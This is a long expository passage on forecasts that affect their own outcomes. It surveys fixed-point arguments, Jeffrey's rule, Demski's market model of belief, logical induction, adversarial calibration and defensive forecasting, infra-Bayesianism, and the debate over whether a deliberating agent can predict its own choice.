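Every existence proof here relies on continuity. The physicist John Barrow criticises Simon's argument on this point in his book *Impossibility*, and in a letter defending the book he insists that Brouwer's theorem can't apply to discrete things such as choices. Three voters are enough to show the problem. If one always votes for A, another always votes for B, and the third votes against whichever candidate is forecast to win, no forecast of the winner can be correct.

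The objection is weaker in a large electorate. If each voter switches at a different forecast, the response jumps by at most one vote where it crosses the diagonal, so some forecast of A's share is right to within one vote. But if thousands of voters switch at the same forecast, for instance when a candidate passes 50%, the jump can be large. Continuity is therefore an assumption about how people respond, which mathematics can't establish. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* similarly argues that the main difficulty in Simon's proof isn't mathematical.

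When the chance of an event jumps as the forecast changes, a forecaster can randomise to make the forecasts correct, but only on average. In an example from *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the chance of an event is x + 0.01 if the forecast x is at most 0.5, and x − 0.01 if it is higher, so every forecast is wrong by 0.01. If the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.5 and 0.502, the event has a chance of 0.51 or 0.492. These average 0.501, the same as the average forecast.

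The forecasts are now correct on average, but anyone who sees a forecast of 0.5 and knows the rule can still work out that the chance is 0.51. The forecaster has also made the event almost as unpredictable as a coin toss. Her expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 0 would make the chance 0.01 and the expected squared error only 0.01. Both forecasts miss the true chance by 0.01, but a forecast of 0 would leave people much better informed about what will happen.

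Randomising helps even less when the jump is large. If Alice's boss promotes her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2, she could choose between credences of 0.49 and 0.51 with equal probability. Her average credence and her average chance of promotion would both be 0.5, but her actual chance would be 1 if she chose 0.49 and 0 if she chose 0.51. Reflective oracles, an idealised construction for agents that reason about one another, also use randomisation to avoid contradictions of this kind.

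### Choosing among several fixed points

When there are several fixed points, as in the bank run, consistency doesn't determine which one to choose. With repeated correction, the fixed point reached depends on where the newspaper started. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* finds that training a forecasting model while ignoring the effects of its predictions also leads it to fixed points, but they may not be good ones.

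Deliberation can end badly in the same way. Suppose the man's appointment book belongs to a benefactor who leaves a gift in whichever city the book names. The gift is worth 2 in Aleppo and 1 in Damascus. If the book is again 90% reliable and x is the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo, going is worth 2(0.1 + 0.8x) and staying is worth 0.9 − 0.8x. If he starts with a credence of 0.2, going is worth 0.52 and staying is worth 0.74. He becomes more confident that he will stay, which makes staying look even better, until he is certain of it. Staying is then worth 0.9 and going is worth 0.2, so he has no reason to reconsider. If he had started with a credence above about 0.29, he would have become certain of going to Aleppo, with an expected gift of 1.8.

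A defender of the equilibrium view can accept this and treat consistency as only one requirement on a prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as a standard of honesty, because people can rely on a forecast only if it matches what will happen once they have heard it. They add that a powerful forecasting system should ideally not consider how to influence the world or, failing that, should choose good fixed points over bad ones. A reward for accuracy may favour some fixed points for reasons unrelated to their consequences. As one precaution, they suggest using a system that reports fixed points only where there is only one and its consequences are desirable.

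## The case for treating predictions and evidence as one kind of thing

The equilibrium view still treats predictions and events as different kinds of thing. Some Bayesians think this division is the real mistake. They hold that evidence, like predictions, comes in degrees, and that a probability can be a forecast for one purpose and evidence for another. Richard Jeffrey supplied the philosophical basis for this view, and Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has extended it into a picture of belief as a market.

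### Evidence without certainty

Conditionalization applies only when an agent becomes certain of something. Jeffrey's best-known example of learning without certainty is a glimpse of a tablecloth by candlelight. Suppose the glimpse raises a guest's credence that the cloth is green from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers her credence that it is blue from 0.7 to 0.4, without making her certain of anything about the cloth. Jeffrey denied that she needs to be certain even of how it looked to her. In *Probability and the art of judgment* (1985), he described radical probabilism as the view that there is "no bedrock of certainty underlying our probabilistic judgments". Someone can give rain a 20% chance without being certain that the air has a particular smell and that it rains on 20% of the days when it smells like that.

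Jeffrey's rule says how the rest of the guest's credences should change. If her credence in E moves to x, then for any hypothesis H

new c(H) = c(H | E) × x + c(H | not E) × (1 − x)

Let H be the hypothesis that her grandmother made the cloth. Her credence in H is 0.8 given that the cloth is green and 0.1 given that it is blue. Before the glimpse, her overall credence in H is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Afterwards it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. The rule assumes that the glimpse changes her credence in each colour but not her credence in H given each colour. When x is 1, the rule reduces to conditionalization. When x is lower, she can later reverse the update. If daylight lowers her credence in green to 0.05, her credence in H falls to 0.135. If her credence in green had been 1, conditionalizing could not have lowered it.

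The x in this rule is the credence the agent ends up with, but people who report uncertain evidence may mean something else by their number. Jacobs (2019), in *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, considers a disease that 1% of people have. A test comes back positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 5% of people who don't. Someone reads a test result in the dark and is 80% sure it is positive. If 80% is this person's final credence in a positive result, Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% probability of disease.

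Judea Pearl's method treats the 80% as the strength of the evidence instead. The glimpse is then four times as likely if the result is positive as if it is negative, and the reader has to combine this with the roughly 6% chance that any result is positive. That makes a positive result about 20% likely and the disease about 3% likely. Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting a belief and Pearl's method as improving one, but admits that it often remains unclear which to use. Even if predictions and evidence are one kind of thing, a person who passes on a probability still has to say whether to treat it as a finished prediction, as Jeffrey's rule does, or as a piece of evidence, as Pearl's method does.

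Jeffrey's rule also leaves open where x comes from. Rudolf Carnap raised this difficulty, now known as the input problem, in letters to Jeffrey in 1957. *Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz 2018) illustrates it with a person who looks at the cloth twice. A second look from the same place should hardly change her credence, but an equally unclear look from a different angle should change it more. The nature of the second look and her credences about the cloth may not fully explain the difference, because it also matters whether she has just had the same experience.

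Schwarz asks how an engineer would build a robot that learns from its senses. The best design gives the robot an extra proposition for each signal its sense organs can produce. These propositions can be bare tags such as "A" and "B", which contain no information about electrochemistry. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the matching tag and conditionalizes on it, and its credence about the colour becomes 0.6 or whatever its background beliefs support. This design brings back certainty, but only about the tags. A radical probabilist can reply that every stage between the eye and the brain is noisy, so there is no particular stage at which a signal becomes an observation. That may be true of people, but an engineer still has to choose where signals enter the robot's calculations.

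Learning by thinking provides a better argument against conditionalization than learning by seeing. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give the claim a credence of about 0.1. She can improve on that by calculating, without observing anything new about the world.

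She can't plan this change of mind in advance either, since she would need to know the answer already. The Dutch book argument for conditionalization assumes that the bookie knows how the agent will update, so it gives no reason to conditionalize when the agent's later credence depends on a calculation that neither of them has finished.

### Beliefs as market prices

Demski treats an agent's credences as prices in a betting market. A share in a proposition pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise, so a credence of 0.5 in rain is a price of 50 cents. Each hypothesis is a trader who tries to make a profit. For example, the hypothesis that the town is wet is a trader who buys rain shares whenever they cost less than 80 cents. An observation is also a trader, called the judge, who has unlimited money and no interest in profit. When it rains, the judge buys every rain share on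 offer until the price reaches $1.

Suppose the first trader buys a share at 50 cents and the price rises to 68 cents. She can sell it for an 18-cent profit before anyone knows whether it will rain. Buying the share was a prediction that its price would rise, and the later price is evidence that she was right. But the 68-cent price is also a prediction, and it may be too high or too low. On this model, every price is a prediction of later prices and evidence about earlier ones. Conditionalization is the special case in which a final buyer pays $1 and never sells.

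An agent in this model can change its mind without making an observation, but it can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction. Suppose its credence in rain is 0.6 today, and it expects that credence to average 0.5 tomorrow. A bookie sells it a rain share for 60 cents. The bookie also pays it 50 cents for a promise to hand over tomorrow's price, whatever that is. The next day the agent hands over the money, and the bookie uses it to buy back the share. The bookie makes 10 cents however the price moves. To avoid such losses, the agent's present credence has to equal the average of the credences it expects to have later.

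If an observation is a trader, there can also be softer judges. A judge can stop before the price reaches $1, as the candlelight does when it moves the price of "green" to 60 cents. It can also have a limited budget, so traders who disagree strongly enough can outbid it. Demski's example of a trader between a judge and a hypothesis is an Occam trader, which buys shares in statements according to how simple they are. It makes money if many simple statements turn out to be true, but it will also hold shares in some that no one can ever prove or refute. Philosophical intuitions are similar in that people use them to judge theories but sometimes give them up because of a good theory.

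Demski compares this range of traders to a scale from collectors, who buy things because they value them, to investors, who buy things to resell. The judge is a pure collector, and an ordinary hypothesis is mostly an investor. A trader's place on this scale is partly a matter of interpretation. The judge's purchases count as the truth only because someone outside the market trusts the judge enough to give it unlimited money.

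Demski is thinking partly of how AI systems are trained. A checker can determine whether a mathematical answer is right, so its feedback is reliable. On a philosophical question, the feedback may be no more reliable than the arguments it is supposed to assess. Demski thinks a system should then treat each as evidence about the other.

### A market that efficient traders cannot exploit

The market model comes from logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues devised to describe reasoning about mathematics with limited time. Each day the reasoner sets prices between 0 and 1 for the sentences of a formal language. A slow theorem prover, which they call the deductive process, adds to a list of proved sentences, and trades are judged against that list. A trader is a program that takes the day's prices as input and outputs how much to buy or sell. The amounts must vary continuously with the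 prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. "Possible" covers every assignment of truth values that the theorem prover hasn't yet ruled out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader, meaning one that can compute its orders in polynomial time, can exploit it. De Finetti's Dutch book argument sets a much stricter standard, because a bookie can win just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Only a logically omniscient reasoner meets that standard.

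Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm sets each day's prices at a point where the traders' demands balance, which is again a fixed point. They prove most of its properties by describing a trader who would get rich if the property failed. For example, the price of any sentence must eventually settle. The probabilities of the two-hypothesis agent in repeated Promotion never settled. A trader could buy its "chance 0.8" hypothesis at 20 cents, sell it at 80 cents and repeat this forever, so a logical inductor's prices can't keep swinging that way.

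The same method shows that prices come to reflect any pattern an efficient trader could use, often long before the theorem prover reaches the relevant sentences. If no efficient trader can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. The rule that a present price should equal the expected later price also becomes a theorem, though it holds only approximately and in the long run.

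### A sentence about its own price

A reasoner that can assign a probability to every sentence must also assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, illustrate the difficulty with an example in which the owner of a brain scanner asks a friend how likely this claim is: "you will assign probability below 80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". Confidence that the claim is true makes it false, and confidence that it is false makes it true. As in Campbell-Moore's version of Alice's promotion, there is no fixed point.

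The formal version has one such sentence for each day. The nth sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these prices converge to 0.8, because a trader could exploit any lasting gap. If the prices stayed at 0.75, the sentences would be true, and a trader could buy shares and make 25 cents on each. If they stayed at 0.85, the sentences would be false, and a trader could sell shares and make 85 cents on each.

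The sentence still switches abruptly from true to false as the price rises past 0.8, but each trader has to reduce its purchases gradually, so there is a price at which the orders balance. This price is so close to 0.8 that efficient traders can't tell which side it is on. To them it looks 80% likely to be just below, because they would buy if it looked any likelier and sell if it looked less likely.

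On the equilibrium view, 0.8 is still the wrong answer. On a day when the price is 0.7999, the sentence is true and should have probability 1, as anyone with enough computing power can work out afterwards. Logical induction drops the condition that f(x) = x and requires only that no efficient strategy can profit from the errors forever. This improves on choosing a forecast by tossing a coin, where anyone who knew the rule could work out the errors, because the errors in logical induction are too unpredictable for efficient traders to exploit.

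These sentences also show that a later price isn't always good evidence. Normally, a reasoner that learns its later credence in a sentence will be above 0.8 should raise its present credence to at least 0.8, because the later credence will reflect more thought. But suppose the sentence is "the reasoner's later credence in this sentence will be below 0.8." If the reasoner learns that this credence will be above 0.8, the sentence must be false, and its present credence should fall to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result, in which the reasoner learns the later price only approximately. If prices are evidence, how a reasoner should use a price depends on whether the sentence is about that price.

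### What the market still takes from outside

In logical induction, the judge is a theorem prover, which is an ordinary source of observations. Its list of proved sentences for each day is fixed in advance, the list only grows, and prices don't affect it. When a sentence is about its own price, the price determines whether the sentence is true, but the theorem prover then calculates the price and reports the result correctly. The theorems therefore keep the orthodox division of roles only between the theorem prover and everything else. They don't cover a market in which all the judges are soft.

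Prices in such a market might stop reflecting events in the world. If traders only ever resold rain shares to one another, the price could stay at 70 cents forever. Each day's price would correctly predict the next day's, whether or not it rained. Demski's softer judges would have to prevent this, and whether they could would depend on how much money they had.

The theorem prover can safely have unlimited money because it never reverses a verdict. It takes money from traders who bet against its verdict and gives it to those who bet on it. If a judge with unlimited money kept moving a price between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy from it at 40, sell to it at 60 and become rich enough to distort every other price.

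Demski suggests that a judge with unlimited money could safely keep the price of some proposition at 5 cents or more. But this judge and the theorem prover can't both have unlimited money, since the theorem prover may refute the proposition and push its price to zero. Demski thinks the general condition is that other traders can't exploit the judge, in a weaker sense than in logical induction, but doesn't define that sense.

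The market also doesn't determine what an agent should do. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about. They also find it unclear whether a logical inductor has good beliefs about "counterpossibilities", meaning what would follow if something logically impossible were true. An agent in the five-and-ten problem needs such beliefs if it can prove that it will take the $5. A bet on what happens if it takes the $10 is void when it takes the $5, so a trader with absurd views about the $10 never loses money on them. The guarantees are also long-run ones, with poor bounds on how long they take to apply, so they don't constrain the friend's credence at 10am tomorrow.

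When there is one stable prediction, the model is more useful for predictions that change the world. Suppose Alice's credence in repeated Promotion is a market price, and a judge reports each result. At a price of 90 cents, a share is worth only 10 cents, so selling is profitable. It stays profitable until the price falls to 50 cents, where neither buyers nor sellers can expect a gain. Alice's corrections always overshot, but traders only have to push the price in the right direction. They don't need to know about the boss, as long as one of them notices that high prices tend to come before failures.

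In Leap, a share is worth its price on average, whatever that price is, so traders have no reason to move the price towards the certainty that would get Bob across the chasm. If the newspaper's forecast in the bank-run example were a market price, trading would push it away from 60 cents and towards either 10 or 90, depending on the starting price. A trader who wants only to profit from accurate prices can do equally well at either, regardless of which one the bank's customers would prefer.

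## The case for forecasts guaranteed against any response

Most of the approaches so far require the agent to know or assume something about how the world will respond. On the equilibrium view, the agent has to know the response function, and a Bayesian learner needs a prior that includes the truth. Some researchers in statistics and game theory instead look for procedures that will have a good record without relying on the right prior, however the environment reacts, even if someone chooses the outcomes to discredit the forecaster. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, accept that Bayesian methods are often optimal, but suggest that a forecaster with the wrong prior may prefer protection against the worst case.

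A good record here usually means calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts 30%, and likewise for every other forecast she uses often. Her calibration score is the average, over all days, of the gap between that day's forecast and the frequency of rain on the days she gave that forecast. A perfect score is 0. If she forecasts 0.3 on 60 days, of which 30 are rainy, and 0.7 on 40 days, of which 28 are rainy, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and her score is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

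### What a Bayesian expects of her own record

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a Bayesian weather forecaster who updates daily is certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. She is also certain of this for any infinite set of test days, such as all days that follow a rainy one, provided that whoever picks them decides on each day before seeing its weather. By her own prior, each forecast has an expected error of zero given everything she knows, so she expects her errors to average out.

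This certainty comes from her prior and may be misplaced. The two-hypothesis agent in repeated Promotion obeys every Bayesian norm, so it is certain that it will be calibrated, but it never is.

Dawid found his own theorem troubling. A forecaster might name a temperature each day that he thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall below. Under his prior, the results are like independent tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum exceeds his figure on 80 of the first 100 days, he has to attribute this to luck, although his prior gave a result this lopsided a chance of less than one in a billion. Raising his next figure because of this record would be sensible but incoherent, because his prior already determines that figure. Dawid concluded that people should hold their priors as tentatively as they would a piece of statistical software, and replace them when the record is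 bad enough.

In a published reply, the statistician Joseph Kadane asked what finite record could show that someone was miscalibrated, since no finite record determines a long-run frequency. He also pointed out that a complete prior would already specify a response to every possible record, though he agreed that no human could write one down.

Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some coherent prior would be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled this out in a single page. Given any prior, let the chance of rain depend on the forecast x as follows:

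f(x) = x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and f(x) = 1 − x if x is higher

This response function has no fixed point. If the forecaster keeps saying 0.3, it rains on 80% of those days, and if she keeps saying 0.6, it rains on 40%. The argument also applies to non-Bayesians whose forecasts follow a fixed rule based on past events.

### Hiding the last digit

Under Oakes's function, a forecaster who always says 0.501 is wrong by only 0.002. In 1985 Dawid described a harsher opponent who, much like Alice's boss in the threshold case, responds to the forecast by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. The rain frequency is then 1 for each forecast below 1/2 and 0 for every other forecast, so the gap between forecast and frequency is always at least 1/2, and so is the calibration score. If the forecaster uses a deterministic rule, an opponent who knows the rule can compute the forecasts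 without seeing them.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that the forecaster can win if she chooses her forecasts partly at random. A later survey, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), gives a short proof. Suppose the opponent had to reveal his strategy, including the probabilities of any random choices. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest hundredth and be very nearly calibrated. Since she has a good reply to each of his strategies, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that she also has one randomised strategy that is good against all of them, which she can use without knowing his. For any margin of error ε, however small, the probability that her score is below ε eventually exceeds 1 − ε.

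The proof shows that such a strategy exists but doesn't give a practical way to carry it out. Foster's (1999) *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* gives a simple strategy that randomises only between neighbouring forecasts. Suppose the forecaster uses ten forecasts, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, each standing for an interval 0.1 wide. If the frequency of rain after some forecast lies inside that forecast's interval, she uses that forecast again. A forecast she has never used also counts as inside its interval.

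Otherwise, it has rained too often or too seldom after each forecast. It must have rained too often after 0.05, whose interval starts at 0, and too seldom after 0.95, whose interval ends at 1. So there are two neighbouring forecasts where it rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. She chooses between those two at random.

For example, suppose it rained on 180 of the 300 days when she said 0.45, and on 80 of the 200 days when she said 0.55. The two intervals meet at 0.5. That is 30 more rainy days after 0.45 than a frequency of 0.5 would give, and 20 fewer after 0.55. Under Foster's rule, she says 0.45 with probability 20/50 = 0.4 and 0.55 with probability 0.6.

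If it rains, saying 0.45 increases the error of 30 by half a day, while saying 0.55 reduces the error of 20 by half a day. Weighting each change by its probability and the size of the error gives 0.4 × 30 × 0.5 = 6 for the increase and 0.6 × 20 × 0.5 = 6 for the reduction, so they cancel. If it stays dry, the two changes swap direction and cancel again. The sum of the squared errors therefore grows on average by no more than a fixed amount each day, so the errors grow only like the square root of the number of days and shrink to zero as a share of all days. The final calibration score is no higher than about 0.05, half the width of an interval, and a finer grid lowers it further.

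The opponent knows that she will forecast either 0.45 or 0.55, but he has to choose the weather before she draws one at random. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, note that the opponent in this literature can usually see everything except the forecaster's randomisation.

### When the forecast leaks

Randomising doesn't help when the opponent sees the drawn forecast before he responds, because he can apply his threshold to it. Newspaper readers see the forecast before they react, and Alice's boss reads her actual credence from her face after any coin she tosses has landed.

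Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, respond by relaxing the calibration standard. Ordinary calibration evaluates forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% separately. In their example, it rains on 80 of the 100 days with the first forecast and on 10 of the 200 days with the second. Each forecast is far off on its own, but across all 300 days it rained on 90, or 30%. Smooth calibration combines nearby forecasts, giving less weight to those further apart.

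Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic procedure can keep the smoothed score below any chosen level after enough days, even if the opponent sees each forecast before he acts. The procedure needs to remember only a fixed number of past days. The forecaster can easily meet this standard against Dawid's opponent by saying 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It then rains every second day, and all her forecasts are close to 50%.

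When people respond to the forecast in a fixed and continuous way, most of the procedure's forecasts must also be close to a fixed point, since otherwise the outcomes would show a lasting error. In repeated Promotion, most of its forecasts would be near 1/2, without any prior information about the boss.

Forecasts that meet the relaxed standard can still harm someone who acts on them. Suppose that a traveller loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and 2 by getting wet, so she carries one whenever the forecast is at least 50%. Against Dawid's opponent, she gets wet on every 49.99% day and carries the umbrella needlessly on every 50.01% day. She loses 1.5 units a day on average, whereas she would lose 1 by always carrying it. Foster and Hart (2021) argue that people should switch gradually when a forecast is close to their threshold. If the traveller tosses a coin to decide whether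 to carry the umbrella whenever the forecast is close to 50%, her average loss falls to 1.

Ordinary calibration protects her even with the sharp rule. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that people who act on calibrated forecasts have no regret in the long run, for any bounded utilities. Having no regret means that they couldn't have done noticeably better by choosing a different act on all the days with a given forecast. But a forecaster can't guarantee ordinary calibration when her forecasts leak.

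### Forecasts that cancel past errors

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), reach a similar guarantee by imagining a sceptic who bets against the forecaster. On each day the sceptic announces a continuous function S, which specifies the size of his bet for every forecast p she might make. She then chooses p, and the weather y turns out to be 1 for rain or 0 for no rain. The sceptic's capital changes by

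S(p) × (y − p)

The forecaster can always stop the bettor from making money. If S(p) is zero for some p, she forecasts that p and there is no bet. If S is positive everywhere, she forecasts 1, and he can't gain because y can't exceed 1. If S is negative everywhere, she forecasts 0. These are the only cases, because S is continuous and can't change sign without passing through zero. The proof assumes nothing about the weather, so an opponent may choose it after seeing the forecast.

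The sceptic's strategy represents a test of the forecasts, and each test gives the forecaster a way to pass it. For calibration, Vovk and colleagues derive a method they call K29. It chooses the p that solves

Σ K(p, pᵢ) × (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

where the sum runs over past days i, and the weight K(p, pᵢ) is 1 when p equals the old forecast pᵢ and falls towards zero as they move apart. The equation asks for a forecast around which past errors cancel.

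Suppose the forecaster faces Dawid's opponent and has said 0.4, after which it rained, and 0.6, after which it stayed dry. Her errors of +0.6 and −0.6 cancel at 0.5, so she says 0.5. It stays dry, which adds an error of −0.5 at 0.5, and the point where the errors cancel moves down. If K is exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/0.04), her next forecast is about 0.40, and it rains. Vovk and colleagues note that her forecasts will eventually converge to 0.5, where no one who reads them with limited precision can detect the error.

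Foster and Hart call this kind of procedure "backcasting", since it corrects past errors without predicting anything. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows how little foresight it may need. If the forecaster only wants her average forecast to match the overall frequency of rain, she can forecast each day whatever happened the day before, and after T days her average will be within 1/T of that frequency. When rainy and dry days alternate, starting with rain, she forecasts 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which meets this standard even though every forecast is wrong.

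Stricter standards require more tests. Perdomo and Recht prove that, for a list of continuous tests, the average error on each test after T days is at most M/√T, where M depends on the number and size of the tests. With 25 tests that each range from −1 to 1, M is at most 5, so after 10,000 days the average error on each test is at most 0.05.

### Predicting people who respond

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Juan Carlos Perdomo, 2025) applies these methods to the problem that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon studied. Their forecaster had to know how people would respond, but Perdomo shows how to find suitable predictions from data alone, even when a small change in the prediction makes the response jump.

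Suppose a hospital predicts each patient's risk of heart disease, and the prediction affects the patient's treatment. The hospital first uses a method such as K29 on n patients, observing each outcome before making the next prediction. This produces n slightly different prediction rules. For each later patient, the hospital picks one of these rules at random. The method's guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the prediction, so it also holds when patients respond in some unknown way.

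The guarantee covers a finite list C of tests that are continuous in the prediction, such as whether predictions are right on average for smokers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on every test is at most

√(|C|/n) + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n)

where |C| is the number of tests. For 100 tests and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.21 after 10,000 patients and 0.021 after a million. The result assumes that predictions affect outcomes but not the features they are based on, such as age or smoking history. It also assumes that the response itself stays the same. If doctors later change how they treat high-risk patients, the old rules lose their guarantee.

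These results guarantee little about any single forecast. A newspaper that has to forecast whether there will be a bank run tomorrow has no past errors to offset, and a good average over the next thousand bank runs would not help its readers.

### Calibrated forecasts that are uninformative or harmful

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while knowing little about what will happen. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters where it rains every other day. One forecasts 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and the other always forecasts 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Their Brier scores differ, at 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, because the Brier score is the sum of calibration error and a refinement term, which measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast.

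Stricter tests don't fully solve this problem. In their survey, Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing such a test, someone who knows nothing about the weather can also have at least a 95% chance by randomising their forecasts, so passing doesn't prove expertise.

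One remedy is to start from an expert's forecasts. Foster and Hart use "calibeating" to mean matching an expert's refinement while removing the calibration error. If an expert says 10% on dry days and 90% on rainy days, a simple method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on past days when the expert gave it. The forecasts soon become 0% and 100%. This works for weather, which forecasts don't affect. If people respond to the forecasts, replacing 90% with 100% may change what happens, and the guarantee includes no comparison with what would have happened under the expert's original forecasts.

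The no-regret result has the same limitation, because it takes the outcomes as given. In the bank-run example, depositors who act on a forecast of 90% may have no regret, since withdrawing is sensible when a run is likely, even though they would all have preferred a forecast of 10%. A smoothly calibrated procedure could settle near any of the three fixed points, 10%, 60% or 90%. Perdomo accepts this point and argues that calibration methods naturally lead to stable predictions, which may be far from the best available.

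### Choosing for the worst case

An agent needs utilities as well as forecasts to decide which outcome to bring about. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, extends worst-case guarantees to decisions. Each of its hypotheses is roughly a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, a hypothesis might be that it never rains on even-numbered days, with no claim about odd-numbered days. An ordinary Bayesian would have to assign some probability to rain on odd-numbered days too.

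The agent values each act by its lowest expected utility over the set and picks the act with the highest value. Suppose its set contains every chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.6, and a ticket pays $100 if it rains. Buying the ticket for $20 has an expected gain of at least $30 − $20 = $10, so the agent buys. At $40, the expected loss could be as much as $10 from buying and $20 from selling, so the agent does neither.

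This relaxes the grain-of-truth condition. The agent needs only a true partial description of its environment, not a hypothesis that covers all of it, including how others respond to its predictions. For suitable collections of hypotheses, the agent can learn to do about as well as that partial description guarantees.

But a partial description of how depositors will respond helps only if it rules out enough possibilities. If the newspaper thinks any probability of a run could follow any forecast, all its forecasts have the same worst case, and it has no reason to prefer 10% to 90%.

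## Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

Unlike AIXI, the embedded agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe predicts its own next action. Some philosophers think that no agent should do this while it is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent has no credences about the acts it is choosing between, and Isaac Levi later summed up the view as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

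*Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) distinguishes a weak version of this thesis from a strong one. On the weak version, people who are still choosing can't be certain what they will choose, while on the strong version, which Spohn and Levi defend, they can't have any credence about it. Only the weak version allows the hungry person in the earlier example to have her credence of 0.6 that she will turn the oven on. Both versions let other people predict what she will do, and Levi also lets her predict her own later choices.

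The strong version limits what she can predict about the rest of the world too. A good meal has a chance of 0.95 with the oven on and 0.05 with it off. If her overall credence in a good meal is 0.59, her credence that she will turn the oven on must be

(0.59 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.6

So if she can't have a credence about the oven, she can't have one about the meal either. Spohn and Levi accept that their thesis extends to every event whose probability depends on the agent's present options. If they are right, a deliberating agent can predict such observations only conditionally on each act, as AIXI does.

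### The betting argument

Spohn's first argument relies on the link between credences and bets. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain should pay up to 0.7 of the prize for a ticket that pays out if it rains. That share is the same whatever the size of the prize, so it can measure her credence.

Bets on one's own acts work differently, because the highest price an agent will pay, as a fraction of the prize, depends on the size of the prize. Suppose an agent can do A, which is worth 10 to it, or B, which is worth 11. Someone offers it a ticket that pays 3 if it does A. If the agent buys the ticket at price p and does A, it gets 10 + 3 − p, which is more than 11 whenever p is below 2, or two-thirds of the prize. If the ticket pays 10 instead, it is worth buying at any price below 9, or nine-tenths of the prize.

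| Prize if the agent does A | Highest price if B is worth 11 | Price as a share of the prize | Highest price if B is worth 12 | Price as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.99 | 98 | 0.98 |

The share of the prize that the agent would pay for a bet on A depends on the size of the prize and on how much better B is than A. The agent sets this price without using its opinion about how likely it was to do A, so the price doesn't measure any belief. Spohn holds that betting rates reveal credences, and concludes that the agent has no credence in A.

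Rabinowicz replies that the calculation assumes the agent is certain to do A once it has bought the ticket. But buying a ticket isn't the same as deciding to act. Suppose the agent pays 8.5 for the ticket that pays 10, and is only 80% sure it will do A. Its expected value is 0.8 × 11.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 9.7, so it would do better to refuse the ticket and do B. Spohn could say that a rational agent is certain to do whatever is best. But an agent that was certain of this, and could work out which act was best, would already be certain what it was going to do, which even the weak version of the thesis rules out.

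Rabinowicz then repairs the argument. Without the ticket, the agent will probably do B. If someone offers the agent the ticket, it will probably buy the ticket and do A. The offer therefore changes the probability that the price was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options, but denies that it therefore lacks credences about them.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, agrees and gives the example of a bet on falling asleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop sharply. This shows that a bet is a poor way to measure a credence if the bet affects the event, not that he had no credence before the bet.

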